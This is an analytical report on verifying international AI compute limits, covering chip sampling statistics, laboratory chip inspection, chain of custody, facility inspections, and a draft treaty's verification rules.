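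The world reached that point by about mid-2026. The research organisation Epoch AI measures the stock of AI chips in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would have the same computing power. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that chipmakers had sold about 12 million H100-equivalents by mid-2025 and about 20 million by the end of that year. The Russian news report *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026) cites Epoch's finding that the total grew by a factor of 2.6 between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026. This implies a stock of about 31 million H100-equivalents, slightly more than the 30 million that Shavit's ten million fast chips represent.

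An agreement between two states might need separate numbers for each. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates China's supply at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, though its authors claim to be right only to within a factor of ten. That estimate includes chips abroad that Chinese companies use remotely, and inspectors in China could not draw those. The formula gives these numbers of samples a year:

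| Size of run to catch | 2.8 million H100s (China) | 20 million H100s (world, end of 2025) | 31 million H100s (world, mid-2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 214,000 | 1.5 million | 2.4 million |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 21,400 | 153,000 | 237,000 |
| 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 430 | 3,100 | 4,700 |

These numbers are rough because they rely on rough estimates of the chip stock. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* gives ranges of about 1.5 times in either direction for most of its chip estimates, and it doesn't subtract retired chips. Some of the chips sold also haven't been installed yet. If chips enter use one quarter after they are sold, about 16 million H100-equivalents would have been running at the end of 2025. A real Verifier would count the chips on its register rather than estimate the stock from sales.

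The calculation also depends on how fast a chip works in practice. Shavit uses 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, roughly what an H100 can do with 16-bit numbers. Epoch AI reports that leading laboratories now widely train with 8-bit numbers, and its *AI Chip Users Documentation* gives the H100's speed for these as 1.979 × 10¹⁵. At that speed, a training run needs half as many chips, and the Verifier must take about twice as many samples. But chips rarely work at full speed. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* assumes 8-bit training at 50% of full speed in its cost estimates, or 0.99 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second for an H100. Shavit's figure therefore remains reasonable, though a Prover with very efficient software would be harder to catch.

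A stock that mixes fast and slow chips can require more samples, because a Prover would choose its fastest chips for a forbidden run and so need fewer of them. Google's TPUv7, for example, performs about 2.3 times as many operations per second as an H100. In a stock of 20 million H100-equivalents, half of it H100s and half TPUv7s, catching a 10²⁵ FLOP run that uses only TPUv7s takes about 252,000 samples if every chip has the same chance of selection. The number falls back to 153,000 if the Verifier makes each chip's chance proportional to its speed.

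### Low limits

The number of chips that must be sampled is inversely proportional to the size of the training run to be detected, so whether random sampling is practical depends largely on the compute limit. With 20 million H100s in the world, a limit of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP requires about as many samples as one laboratory might handle. A limit of 10²⁴ FLOP requires 500 times as many, or 8% of the world's chips every year. A year-long run of that size needs only 32 H100s, and finding them among 20 million by random sampling would be expensive.

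*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would ban training above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval above 10²². For the lower threshold, the formula gives 153 million samples a year, more than seven times the number of chips. Sampling at that rate saves no work, so the Verifier would do better to monitor every chip continuously. The draft treaty relies mainly on keeping chips in monitored facilities.

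False alarms also become a problem with large samples. If an examination wrongly reports tampering on one in a thousand chips that haven't been tampered with, examining 3,100 chips a year would produce about three false alarms. Examining 1.5 million would produce about 1,500, which would make real violations hard to pick out.

A fixed limit also becomes harder to verify over time. Epoch AI finds that the computing power added each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. If the total stock keeps growing 2.6 times a year, the number of samples needed to detect a run of any given size will grow at the same rate. Shavit notes that better algorithms reduce the compute needed to reach a given ability, so a Verifier concerned with abilities would also have to lower its limit. He expects runs near the frontier to remain easy to detect because they grow along with the stock. Random sampling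 is therefore much better suited to an agreement that covers only the largest runs than to one that tries to hold AI at a fixed level.

### Drawing chips or drawing sites

Shavit's formula applies when the Verifier samples chips. Sampling sites requires a different calculation, because the result depends on how the owner has distributed the training run across them.

Suppose an owner has 100,000 chips spread equally across 20 sites and uses 5,000 of them for a forbidden run. As before, 95% of the chips in the run hold a snapshot. A randomly chosen chip has a 5% chance of belonging to the run, and so a 4.75% chance of exposing it. The Verifier must inspect 48 randomly chosen chips to have a 90% chance of detecting the run, wherever the 5,000 chips are. Those 48 chips will be at about 18 of the 20 sites.

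If the Verifier picks sites at random from a list of 20 and the training run fills exactly one of them, each visit has a 5% chance of being to the right site. Reading one chip per site, the Verifier needs 19 visits for a 90% chance of detecting the run. Reading more chips or using better instruments would save at most one visit, because even an inspector who never overlooked a run would have to visit 18 sites.

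If the run is spread evenly, with 250 chips at every site, one visit is enough if the inspector reads 48 chips there. Reading one chip at each of the 20 sites would give only a 62% chance of finding the run.

| Arrangement of the run | If the Verifier draws chips | If the Verifier draws sites |
|---|---|---|
| All at one site | 48 chips | 19 visits, reading 1 chip at each |
| Spread evenly over 4 sites | 48 chips | 9 visits, reading 10 chips at each |
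| Spread evenly over all 20 sites | 48 chips | 1 visit, reading 48 chips |

The Verifier doesn't know the arrangement in advance. To be safe in all three cases, it could visit 19 sites and read at least five chips at each. This takes about twice as many chips as random drawing requires, and inspectors would have to enter nearly all of the owner's buildings. If the owner ships the chips, the per-chip regime needs no visits, but almost every site has to send a few.

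A forbidden training run could realistically occupy one site or several. Epoch AI lists a single data centre with the computing power of 300,000 H100s in June 2025 and finds that the record has doubled every seven months since August 2024. At Shavit's rate, 300,000 H100s would complete 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 19 days, so a forbidden run can easily fit into one site. But *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) projects that the leading AI supercomputer would need 9 gigawatts by June 2030, and suggests that companies may respond to power shortages by spreading a training run over several sites. This would make the run easier to find through site visits.

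Real sites also differ in size, so a Verifier can rule out those too small to hold a whole run. A year-long run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 15,900 H100s, and no smaller site could host it alone. Inspectors could visit the largest sites often and the rest occasionally, in case several small sites share a run. A year-long run of 10²⁵ FLOP takes only 317 H100s, which almost any commercial data centre could hold. Low compute limits therefore weaken both per-chip and per-facility inspection, because inspectors must sample more chips and more sites could plausibly host a run.

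### Tampering that an examination misses

The formula assumes that the Verifier has a complete list of chips, draws from it at random and always notices tampering. If the owner uses chips that aren't on the list, sampling from the list will never detect the run. The same is true of listed chips that the Verifier can't inspect. If the owner in the example were allowed to declare two of its 20 sites off limits for military secrecy, it could do the run at those sites.

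The third assumption matters because the owner can choose how to cheat. It can leave the logging alone and hope that any of the run's chips that the Verifier draws are among the 5% without a snapshot. Or it can disable the logging on every chip and hope that the laboratory doesn't notice. Shavit assumes that the laboratory always detects tampering, so the second option always fails. If the laboratory instead detects tampering with probability d, and d is below 95%, tampering becomes the better choice and d replaces q in the formula.

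In the example with 100,000 chips and a run on 5,000 of them, the Verifier would need 91 draws instead of 48 if it noticed half the cases, and 460 if it noticed a tenth. For a run of 10²⁵ FLOP among 20 million H100s, the annual number of draws would rise from 153,000 to 290,000 if it noticed half the cases, and to 1.45 million if it noticed a tenth.

This arithmetic works only if the misses are independent, as when an examiner overlooks a scratch on one chip but sees it on the next. Some attacks might leave no trace that the laboratory's methods can find, and the owner would use the same attack on all 5,000 chips. In that case d is zero, and examining more chips by the same methods does not help. Improving the examinations may therefore be more useful than enlarging the sample.

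### Runs shared between owners

Suppose ten owners have 100,000 chips each, and each contributes 500 to a joint 5,000-chip run, perhaps on their government's orders. A Verifier that examines 48 chips from only one owner has a 20% chance of finding the run, compared with 90% if that owner had supplied all 5,000 chips.

Shavit's solution is to monitor all owners in the background, as if they were one large Prover with the combined stock. In the example, the Verifier would draw 484 chips from a million, or about 48 from each owner. Each owner would face no more inspections than if the Verifier suspected it of doing the whole run alone. Sharing a run gives owners no advantage as long as the Verifier examines the same proportion of everyone's chips. One chip is also enough to expose every owner sharing the run, because its snapshot must match a training transcript that covers the whole run.

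A Verifier that audits owners separately and skips those that seem too small could miss a training run split among them. An owner with 1,000 H100s can't complete a run of 1.27 × 10²⁶ FLOP in a year, but five such owners together could. Two random draws from their combined 5,000 chips would be enough for a 90% chance of detection, but only if the Verifier includes these small owners in its sampling.

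Auditing only the biggest companies would leave many chips uninspected. Epoch AI finds that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. The other 29% equals 5.8 million H100s, enough for about 365 runs of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP a year. Many developers also rent their chips, and one customer could divide a run among several cloud companies without any of them knowing about the others' shares. Shavit's framework covers this case, provided the Verifier samples every company involved.

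Combined monitoring would burden some states much more than others. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, 72% of the AI computing power sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. If inspectors examined the same proportion everywhere, about 110,000 of the 153,000 samples for a 10²⁵ FLOP limit would come from American data centres and 15,000 from Chinese ones.

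## How would inspection at a central laboratory work?

A chip inspection, as Shavit outlines it, consists of three checks. The laboratory confirms the serial number, reads the log, and looks for physical tampering with the parts that keep the log. He says much less about getting the chip out of a working data centre and to the laboratory without anyone altering or exchanging it. Each step on the way requires someone to trust someone else:

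| Step | Who has to trust whom | What would break the chain of custody |
|---|---|---|
| Random draw | The owner trusts the Verifier not to pick targets, and the Verifier trusts that the owner can't predict the draw | One side controls the random numbers |
| Notice and sealing | The Verifier trusts the owner, who is alone with the chip | The owner alters or swaps the chip before the seal goes on |
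| Removal | The Verifier trusts the owner's technicians | They keep back a part that holds evidence |
| Transport | Both sides trust the carrier and the seal | Someone opens the container and reseals it |
| Identity check | The Verifier trusts the register and the chip's signature | Another chip passes as the one drawn |
| Log reading and examination | Both sides trust the laboratory's staff and equipment | The laboratory causes the damage it reports |
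| Return | The owner trusts the laboratory | Someone there alters the chip |

### Drawing the chip

A random number selects a chip from the serial numbers in the register. Neither the Verifier nor the owner should control this number. A Verifier that controlled it could keep drawing chips from a rival's most important project, and an owner that could predict it could keep a forbidden run off the chips about to be drawn. In the standard cryptographic solution, each side picks a secret number and gives the other a hash of it. Both then reveal their numbers, and the sum selects the chip. The hashes prevent either side from changing its number after seeing the other's.

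The owner may say that a chip drawn for inspection is broken or lost. Shavit proposes recording such losses in the register and allowing an investigation if many of one owner's chips disappear. But even a few excuses can make a random sample unreliable. If a forbidden run occupies 5% of an owner's chips, a sample of 48 contains an average of 2.4 chips from the run. An owner allowed to excuse three drawn chips could remove all of the run's chips from the sample about 78% of the time. The owner would therefore have to keep broken chips and hand them over when drawn, and a missing chip would have to count against the owner almost as heavily as one that failed the examination.

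### Between notice and sealing

Once owners are told which chip has been drawn, they could alter it before anyone seals it, and the laboratory's later work depends on the chip's condition not having changed since the draw. Avellar and Grunewald would give owners 24 to 48 hours to ship a chip. That deadline suits a check on location, since a chip on another continent might not arrive in time, but it weakens a check on tampering because it gives the owner up to two days of unsupervised access.

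Chips could also attest to their logs in advance, as Shavit proposes for firmware. Each chip would regularly send the Verifier a signed hash of its log. If an owner changed old entries after receiving notice, the log would no longer match the hashes already sent. Data centres without outside connections could not use this method.

Another possibility is to seal the hardware before the draw. Baker and colleagues discuss tamper-evident enclosures for monitoring devices and tamper-evident cameras in data centres. If servers always ran inside tamper-evident enclosures, they would already be sealed when the notice arrived. But technicians have to open servers for repairs, and each repair would need a witness and a new seal.

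Who applies the seal also matters. An inspector at the rack could do it within minutes, but an owner who prefers shipping is unlikely to let one in. If the owner's staff apply a seal supplied by the Verifier, they decide when the interval ends. A handover at the gate soon after notice is a plausible compromise, although the Verifier then has to know who is making the handover. Avellar and Grunewald cite a case in which a defendant posed as an assistant from the facility's local law firm during an inspection. They recommend checking company representatives' credentials against a list submitted beforehand and taking timestamped, geotagged photographs of the equipment.

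### What has to come out of the rack

The minimum interval depends on the hardware. Shavit wrote in 2023 that AI chips generally sit in "easily-removable servers". In the large rack systems of 2025, the removable unit is a liquid-cooled compute tray. Nvidia says its GB200 rack holds 18 of these trays, each with four Blackwell AI chips and two ordinary processors, plus nine trays of switches that link the 72 AI chips.

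The server maker Lenovo publishes instructions for the newer GB300 version. *Remove compute tray* instructs technicians to power off the tray, disconnect its power cords and all external cables, and take out the drives before returning a failed tray. *Install compute tray* lists equipment including a lift, a pump, a nitrogen cylinder, caps for the coolant connectors, a spill kit, and a shipping carton and pallet.

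Taking out less than a tray is harder. Lenovo's *Remove the GB200-NVL4 board*, which covers a different system, has technicians lift out a whole board of chips using a special fixture and handles for the cooling plates. Nvidia's *DGX GB200 Service Manual* (2025) gives customers procedures for replacing power supplies, power-shelf modules and cache drives, but not compute trays or single AI chips. An owner who has to ship one chip from a DGX GB200 rack will in practice ship its whole tray, including three other chips that weren't selected for inspection. This is unlikely to change with Nvidia's next generation, Vera Rubin, since Electronic Design's *Taking the Data Center to the Next Level* (2025) describes a liquid-cooled compute tray for those chips too.

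Removing a tray disrupts more than the four chips in it. According to Lenovo, all 72 chips in a GB300 rack communicate as one fabric. A training job that uses the whole rack would lose the parts of the model held in that tray, and the owner would probably have to restart from the last checkpoint with a spare tray or fewer chips. Lenovo's removal steps also refer technicians to the procedure for powering off the rack, so the other 68 chips may stop for a while too. Owners face similar disruption whenever a tray fails. But if every sampled chip sat in a four-chip tray, the 3,100 samples a year needed to catch a run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP among 20 million H100s would take about 12,400 chips out of service.

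The Verifier gains little from the three extra chips. They have probably worked on the same job as the drawn chip, which already has a 95% chance of holding a snapshot after 30 days. Reading all four logs raises the chance of finding a snapshot to almost 100%, which cuts the number of draws by only about 5%.

Shavit's premise still partly holds. Technicians can still remove the hardware and put it on a pallet, and manufacturers publish the steps. But they have to handle coolant and bring up a lift, so a tray won't reach the gate within minutes of the notice. Someone, or at least a trusted camera, would have to watch the tray until it gets there.

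### Transport, identity and the log

The owner may remove the storage before the tray leaves, so the two sides need to agree beforehand which parts count as storage. On older hardware, where the host processor manages the logging, the log might be on a drive that the owner wants to keep.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a paper trail for the journey, in which responsibility for a diverted chip falls on its latest holder. That gives every carrier a reason to guard the tray. But only the seal can show whether someone opened the container on the way, and only if the laboratory has a record of how the seal looked when it was applied. The owner may also want a representative to travel with the tray. This has a precedent in nuclear arms control, where Baker and colleagues note that the host's representatives accompany foreign inspectors continuously.

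When a chip arrives, the laboratory checks that the serial number marked on it, the one read electronically, and the one drawn for inspection all match. Shavit points out that a match also shows the owner hasn't secretly resold the chip. Since labels are easy to copy, the laboratory should also have the chip sign a fresh random message with its private key. A replica would fail this test unless someone had extracted the key from the real chip.

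The laboratory then has to switch the tray on to read the stored hashes. An ordinary workbench isn't equipped for this because the trays in Nvidia's rack get their power from shared power shelves, and the power and coolant connections are at the back of the rack. The laboratory would need a compatible rack for every system it inspects.

### Examining a chip without destroying it

The main advantage of a laboratory is its instruments, since an inspector in a data centre could check the serial number and read the log just as well. Laboratory staff can examine the chip's packaging under a microscope and compare it with a record from the factory. Scher and Thiergart think it is easy to verify that nobody has tampered with a chip if the chip was tamper-evident to begin with. If a chip lacks tamper-evident packaging, staff have to look for changes in the chip itself.

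A laboratory could run the chip and compare its electrical behaviour with that of a trusted reference chip. *Two Countermeasures Against Hardware Trojans Exploiting Non-Zero Aliasing Probability of BIST* (2015) describes a version that compares the frequencies of small test circuits built into both chips, though a dishonest manufacturer could alter those circuits too. According to *Rapid mapping of digital integrated circuit logic gates via multi-spectral backside imaging* (2016), an electrical test has to account for the many ways a hidden circuit might switch on and act, whereas an image of the layout shows the circuit directly. But a chip contains so much detail that just recording all of it at the scale of its smallest features with a conventional laser-scanning microscope would take between several hours and tens of days.

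X-rays can image the inside of a chip with its layers still in place. A team at the Paul Scherrer Institute in Switzerland has reached a resolution of 4 nanometres, according to Physics Today's *Imaging advance enables 3D maps of the smallest microchips* (2024). That is fine enough to show the transistors in modern chips, but the X-rays came from a synchrotron, a particle accelerator that fills a large building. Collecting the data for one three-dimensional image took 40 hours, which an upgrade to the synchrotron could in theory reduce to an hour.

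Equipment that fits in an ordinary laboratory is much less precise. Fonseca, Levine and colleagues (2026), in *Using a 4-megapixel hybrid photon counting detector*, put the resolution of most commercial X-ray tools at 300 nanometres to 1 micrometre. Their own instrument, at the US standards institute NIST, resolved 75 to 80 nanometres. In just over 10 hours it imaged about 1,200 cubic micrometres of a chip from the 130-nanometre generation, which is decades old. The team estimates that it could have produced a comparable image in under two hours. Even at two hours per region, imaging one square millimetre of the same circuit would take nearly eight months. The team also had to thin the sample to about 12 micrometres and coat its back with platinum before imaging. Such preparation can ruin the chip, even though the X-ray imaging itself leaves the examined region intact.

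### Taking a chip apart

Laboratories usually destroy a chip to see its circuits. Staff grind or etch away one layer at a time, photograph each layer under an electron microscope, and compare the pictures with the design or a reference chip. Chipmakers already do this to diagnose failures, and companies do it in patent disputes.

*Red Team vs. Blue Team* (Puschner, Moos and colleagues, 2022) is the best published test of how well this kind of inspection finds hidden changes. It compared four manufactured chips with their design files. One group added or replaced cells to create 40 discrepancies among 3.4 million logic cells. The other removed the silicon from the back of each chip, imaged the lowest layer and used software to compare every cell with the design.

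| Chip generation | Area imaged | Microscope time | Changes found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 2.09 mm² | 34 hours | 10 of 10 | 136 |
| 65 nm | 1.85 mm² | 23 hours | 10 of 10 | 6 |
| 40 nm | 1.05 mm² | 53 hours | 10 of 10 | 15 |
| 28 nm | 0.96 mm² | 36 hours | 7 of 10 | 360 |

Puschner and colleagues conclude that the method can work on large chips if the images are good enough. But on the newest chip, the software missed half of the replaced cells, and fewer than 2% of the cells it flagged were real changes, so people would have to review hundreds of suspicious spots. Dust and debris caused some of the false alarms across the four chips.

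Current AI chips are far larger and have smaller features. At the 28-nanometre rate of about 37 hours per square millimetre, one microscope would take 3.4 years to image a single layer of an 800-square-millimetre die, close to the size of the H100's. Baker and colleagues cite a figure of up to 100 layers for modern chips. *Two Countermeasures Against Hardware Trojans* cites an estimate that good images of a contact layer, which joins the transistors to the wiring, cost 16 times as much as images of a metal layer.

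Baker and colleagues suggest two ways to save time. The laboratory could examine only the part of the chip that handles security. It could also work in parallel, with a separate copy of the chip for each layer, several samples under the microscope at once, and many electron beams on each sample. They warn that working in parallel takes more equipment and destroys more chips.

If the Verifier suspects the designer or the factory, the laboratory can spread the work over many copies of a chip, because every chip of the same model should contain the same hidden circuit. If it suspects the owner of altering one particular chip, the laboratory has to examine that chip. A sensible laboratory would probably take apart a few chips from each model and production batch, and use quicker tests on the thousands selected at random. Shavit assumes that one inspector can check at least 1,000 chips a year,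 or about four per working day, which is plausible only for the quicker tests.

To compare a chip with its design, the laboratory also needs the design, which has to come from the chipmaker. The laboratory must first show that the chip's physical layout matches the disclosed layout, and then that this layout implements the disclosed circuit. Rerunning the software that turned the circuit into a layout may not settle the second point, because the software doesn't always produce the same result and can occupy 20,000 to 100,000 processor cores for one design. If the designer is under suspicion, experts also have to search the disclosed circuit for deliberate weaknesses. Because nobody can repeat a destructive test on the same chip, the chip's owner would want its own experts present and copies of all the images in case the test leads to an accusation.

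### What the owner gains and risks

Shipping trays to a laboratory keeps foreign inspectors away from the owner's staff, network and data centre layout. Most of the owner's data also stays on site, because the trays are shipped with their drives removed and their working memory empty. A company that guards its model weights closely, or a state whose chips are in a military building, may well accept losing a few trays more readily than a visit from inspectors.

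The tray can still contain secrets when it is shipped, and the laboratory has the same unlimited physical access to it that the owner had. If a processor or network card in the tray holds keys that unlock data elsewhere, the owner has to make sure those keys no longer work before shipping. Erasing the keys from the tray could look like tampering, so the agreement would have to list what the owner may erase.

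Taking a chip apart also exposes the chipmaker's secret design. Baker and colleagues think the loss of secrecy may be smaller than it appears, because thieves have reportedly already obtained much of the design of leading AI chips.

When the laboratory returns a tray, the owner has to check that nobody has damaged it or added anything to it, with no better tools than the Verifier had on the outward journey. For monitoring devices supplied by a Verifier, Baker and colleagues propose that the Prover scan them and take a random sample apart. An owner could treat returned trays the same way, but it would be simpler not to take them back. The Verifier would pay for a new tray straight from the factory, enter its serial numbers in the register, and store or destroy the old one. This would also replace any chips that the laboratory had dismantled.

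### What a chip on a bench cannot show

A log shows what one chip held in its memory at certain moments. The wiring that connected it to other chips stays in the rack, and Shavit leaves methods for confirming past connections outside the scope of his framework. He suggests exempting chips for teaching and small-scale research from logging if their links are too limited for large training runs, but a laboratory could not tell whether an exempt chip had stayed within those limits.

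The laboratory also couldn't tell what was installed next to a chip it examined. Baker and colleagues describe a cluster in which the owner mixes chips that keep records with chips that don't, so part of the work goes unrecorded. They suggest that each chip check whether its neighbours are running the required software, or that the host processor list the identity of every chip in the cluster in its signed certificate. A laboratory could then read the list along with the log. If the chips lack this feature, the Verifier has to send someone to look at the rack.

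## What would inspectors do on a visit to a facility?

Inspectors who visit a data centre can see the racks, the cables between the chips and whatever else the owner has installed around them, none of which is visible in a laboratory. Most of the proposed procedures come from nuclear inspections. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) proposes five for data centres and chip stores: accountancy reports, searches for undeclared items, checks for tampering and missing chips, video cameras, and verification of the building's design. The paper tentatively rates a wider system that includes them as highly reliable, but only for keeping track of where chips are. Inspectors can't find out what the chips have computed just by walking through the building.

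### From the floor plan to the loading dock

Before the first visit, the owner declares the site's design, including rooms, rack positions, power supply, cooling and network links. Inspectors then walk through the building with the plan and look for anything that isn't on it, such as an extra hall or a fibre cable that runs through a wall. Cables matter because a cluster that looks too small for a forbidden training run may be networked with another next door. Scher and Thiergart also suggest comparing the electricity a site uses with what its declared chips should need, although this is difficult where old and new chips, or AI chips and ordinary ones, share a building.

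Next, the inspectors count the chips. A facility with 100,000 chips would fill about 1,400 of Nvidia's 72-chip racks, with four chips in each of 25,000 removable trays. Inspectors can count racks and trays by eye, but the markings on the chips are hidden inside the liquid-cooled trays. They could electronically read every chip's identity number, compare the numbers with the register, and open a random sample of trays to look for replicas. If 1% of the trays held replicas, the inspectors would have to open 230 for a 90% chance of finding one. Even a discrepancy that small matters, because the 1,000 missing chips could perform about 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in a year if they were as fast as an H100.

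Inspectors can also read the logs of sampled chips in place. Summarizing Shavit's scheme, Curtis and Wyckoff describe inspectors who sample chips at training centres to confirm that the owner has reported the chips' snapshots, hasn't tampered with the chips and bought them lawfully. A chip's signed answer proves that the chip exists, but not that it is in the rack in front of the inspector. If the request travels over the owner's network, the owner could forward it to the chip at another site. Inspectors could prevent this by connecting their own reader directly to the tray, if the owner allows it. Inspectors can't bring an electron microscope, so a suspicious chip still has to go to a laboratory.

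Seals help cover the time between visits. Inspectors photograph each numbered seal when they apply it, and check at the next visit that nobody has broken or replaced it. The IAEA has more than 23,000 seals and over 1,400 surveillance cameras worldwide, according to figures cited in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Sealing every tray at just one site with 100,000 chips would take more seals than that. Sealing the racks instead would take only about 1,400 seals, but technicians would have to break one whenever they replaced a tray.

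Cameras can record repairs. Data centres already have cameras, but Scher and Thiergart expect inspectors to install their own, pointed at the chips, to show whether anyone removes, adds or modifies hardware. A camera can show a technician replacing a tray, but not what is inside the new tray.

The last step is to control the entrances. All equipment passes through a few gates that both sides watch, and inspectors check any chips going in or out against the register. Scher and Thiergart think the fences and cameras that data centres already have are probably sufficient, provided both sides can monitor them. Data can still leave by cable, and stopping or measuring this flow requires instruments on the network.

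### What could begin with present hardware

Most of these steps don't depend on the design of the chip.

| Step | Feature needed in the chip | Possible with present hardware? |
|---|---|---|
| Compare the building with its declared design | None | Yes |
| Count chips and match serial numbers | A serial number | Yes, but an owner can copy the numbers |
| Confirm that a chip is genuine | A secret key that the owner can't extract | Partly, since some chips have keys of uncertain strength |
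| Read sampled logs | Logging firmware and protected storage | No |
| Check seals on racks and trays | None | Yes |
| Watch the chips with cameras | None | Yes |
| Control the entrances | None | Yes |

An agreement signed tomorrow could therefore begin with a fairly good inventory of chips, but not with a record of their work.

Scher and Thiergart rate the feasibility of many such measures and estimate how long each would take to put into practice. They give a "high" rating to counting chips (less than a year), joint control of the entrances (less than two years), verifying chip identities (one to three years) and tamper-evident chips (one to five years). For chip identities, they warn that basic serial numbers won't withstand a determined cheat. They rate logging weights on the chip, which Shavit's scheme needs, "medium" and estimate one to five years.

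"High" means that Scher and Thiergart know of no major technological hurdle. "Medium" means that some innovation is necessary, but that fewer than 200 experts could probably achieve it in a year. They have low confidence in most of these estimates, which assume political support on the scale of the American response to the attacks of 11 September 2001. The ratings therefore show that inspectors would know how to count chips, but not that a government would let them in. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes physical inspection as ready to use, but labour-intensive and unable to provide continuous monitoring.

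### Routine visits, short notice and permanent presence

Announced visits every 90 days are the easiest for the owner, who can schedule repairs around them, assign escorts and put confidential work away. But an owner who knows the dates could also lend 1,000 chips to a secret site for 60 days and return them to their racks before the inspectors arrive.

Random visit dates make it riskier to remove chips temporarily. If the chips are away for D days in a year and inspectors make n visits at random times that year, the chance that at least one visit falls during the absence is 1 − (1 − D/365)ⁿ. For a 60-day absence, four visits a year give a 51% chance and twelve give 88%. For a 19-day absence, twelve visits give only 47%, and inspectors would need 44 for a 90% chance.

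These figures assume that the owner can't return the chips between the notice and the inspection. With 24 hours' notice, this is probably true if 250 heavy trays are in another city, but less certain if they are in the building next door. Controlled entrances would help because the chips couldn't leave unnoticed.

Logs would reduce the number of visits needed. If chips keep a permanent record, inspectors can find evidence of a violation after it has ended. Without logs, they can find missing or extra chips, but they can't tell whether a complete set of chips was used for a forbidden run during the previous month.

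Short-notice visits are more disruptive. The owner has to keep escorts available at all times and may have to interrupt maintenance or secret work. Opening a single tray for inspectors may stop a whole rack. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* proposes starting with trial inspections of only the largest clusters. Inspectors might examine only a random sample of chips or racks to check whether anyone had tampered with the remote monitoring.

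Inspectors stationed permanently at a facility can watch every delivery and respond immediately when a camera fails. They needn't stop any machines to do this, so the site may run more smoothly than under surprise visits. But over the years they will learn a good deal about the owner's staff, routines and the size of its projects.

Permanent inspectors would still miss some things. Nobody can tell by looking at a rack whether it is training a model or serving one to customers. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) lists ways to evade inspections of AI developers, including concealing code and finishing the work in an organisation that hasn't registered as a developer. In the second case, inspectors stationed at the registered company would see nothing unusual.

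### The draft treaty of November 2025

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, includes a permanent presence by inspectors. The institute is a non-profit concerned that advanced AI could cause human extinction. The treaty would apply to every "covered chip cluster", meaning any set of AI chips with more computing capacity or memory than 16 H100s. Chips belong to one cluster if they are in the same place, if the links between their machines carry more than 25 gigabits per second in total, or if they work together over a network. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals would be affected. But three ordinary eight-chip servers in one building would qualify, as would a single 72-chip Nvidia rack.

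Governments would have 120 days to move all covered clusters into declared facilities and submit a register of each cluster's location, chip types, serial numbers and network links. They would update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips, so an unannounced shipment would itself be a violation. A broken chip would count as a working one until the treaty's technical body had certified its destruction.

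The draft sets three limits on training:

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10²³ FLOP | Prohibited |
| Above 10²² FLOP, but below the prohibited levels | Allowed with written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the facility |

The definition of a covered cluster is based on these numbers. Running 8-bit arithmetic at half their peak speed, 16 H100s would take 7.3 days to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴, so a prohibited run on undeclared chips would be impractically slow. The drafters set the ban slightly below the compute used for models near the state of the art in August 2025, to leave a margin for better algorithms. Existing models have a separate limit because 50 to 100 of them had already been trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025. Many of these are freely available, so the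 treaty can't stop people from running them, but the limit is meant to prevent large modifications.

At declared facilities, owners would have to accept continuous on-site verification of how they use their chips. The technical body could choose from a list of methods that includes resident inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, measuring instruments, features in the chips and re-runs of declared work. The drafters require access mainly because remote monitoring isn't secure enough. An owner could exploit weaknesses in the chips or not install the required firmware. The drafters expect sufficiently secure chip features to take another two to five years to develop.

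The low limits strengthen their case. At the H100 speed that Shavit uses, 100,000 chips could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in less than three hours. Even daily visits would probably miss a run that short.

If the technical body can't verify what a set of chips is doing, the owner must switch them off. Inspectors can confirm that the chips are off without new technology. Scher and Thiergart point out that AI chips need racks, cooling and network equipment to run, so chips stacked on a table are plainly not running.

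The drafters cite American precedents for stationing inspectors at a facility permanently. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has two resident inspectors at each commercial nuclear power plant, and slaughterhouses can't operate without federal inspectors on site. These examples show that businesses can function with inspectors in the building, but in both cases the inspectors work for the owner's own government.

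The draft also allows challenge inspections of suspected sites. The host country must grant access within 24 hours, and until it does, officials may watch the site and search people and vehicles that leave. A country can face at most 20 challenge inspections a year, and both it and the accuser must have approved the inspectors. But the Executive Council must agree to each inspection by consensus. Its initial members are the United States and China, so either could veto an inspection on its own territory. The two governments would then have to rely on their own intelligence services and the permanent inspectors at declared sites. The drafters acknowledge that the political will for such a treaty doesn't yet exist, and propose building up to it in stages.

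### What owners fear, and how well the safeguards work

A company's most valuable secret is usually the weights of its models. Inspectors can't memorise terabytes of numbers, so the danger comes from devices they could connect to the machines. The draft treaty forbids inspectors from removing data or storage devices from a training facility, and escorts could make sure nobody approaches a server alone. These safeguards are weakest when the inspection needs equipment next to the owner's hardware, such as a camera or a log reader. The owner will want to take the equipment apart to look for hidden transmitters, and the Verifier will then worry that the owner has altered it.

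Inspections make trade secrets easier to steal because inspectors can remember what they see. Under the draft, the technical body's staff would have supervised access to all the code and data for any run above 10²² FLOP. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* suggests giving inspectors enough access to rule out an unauthorised run, but not enough to see exactly which tasks the chips perform. An owner could agree on a route through the building with the inspectors and cover sensitive equipment.

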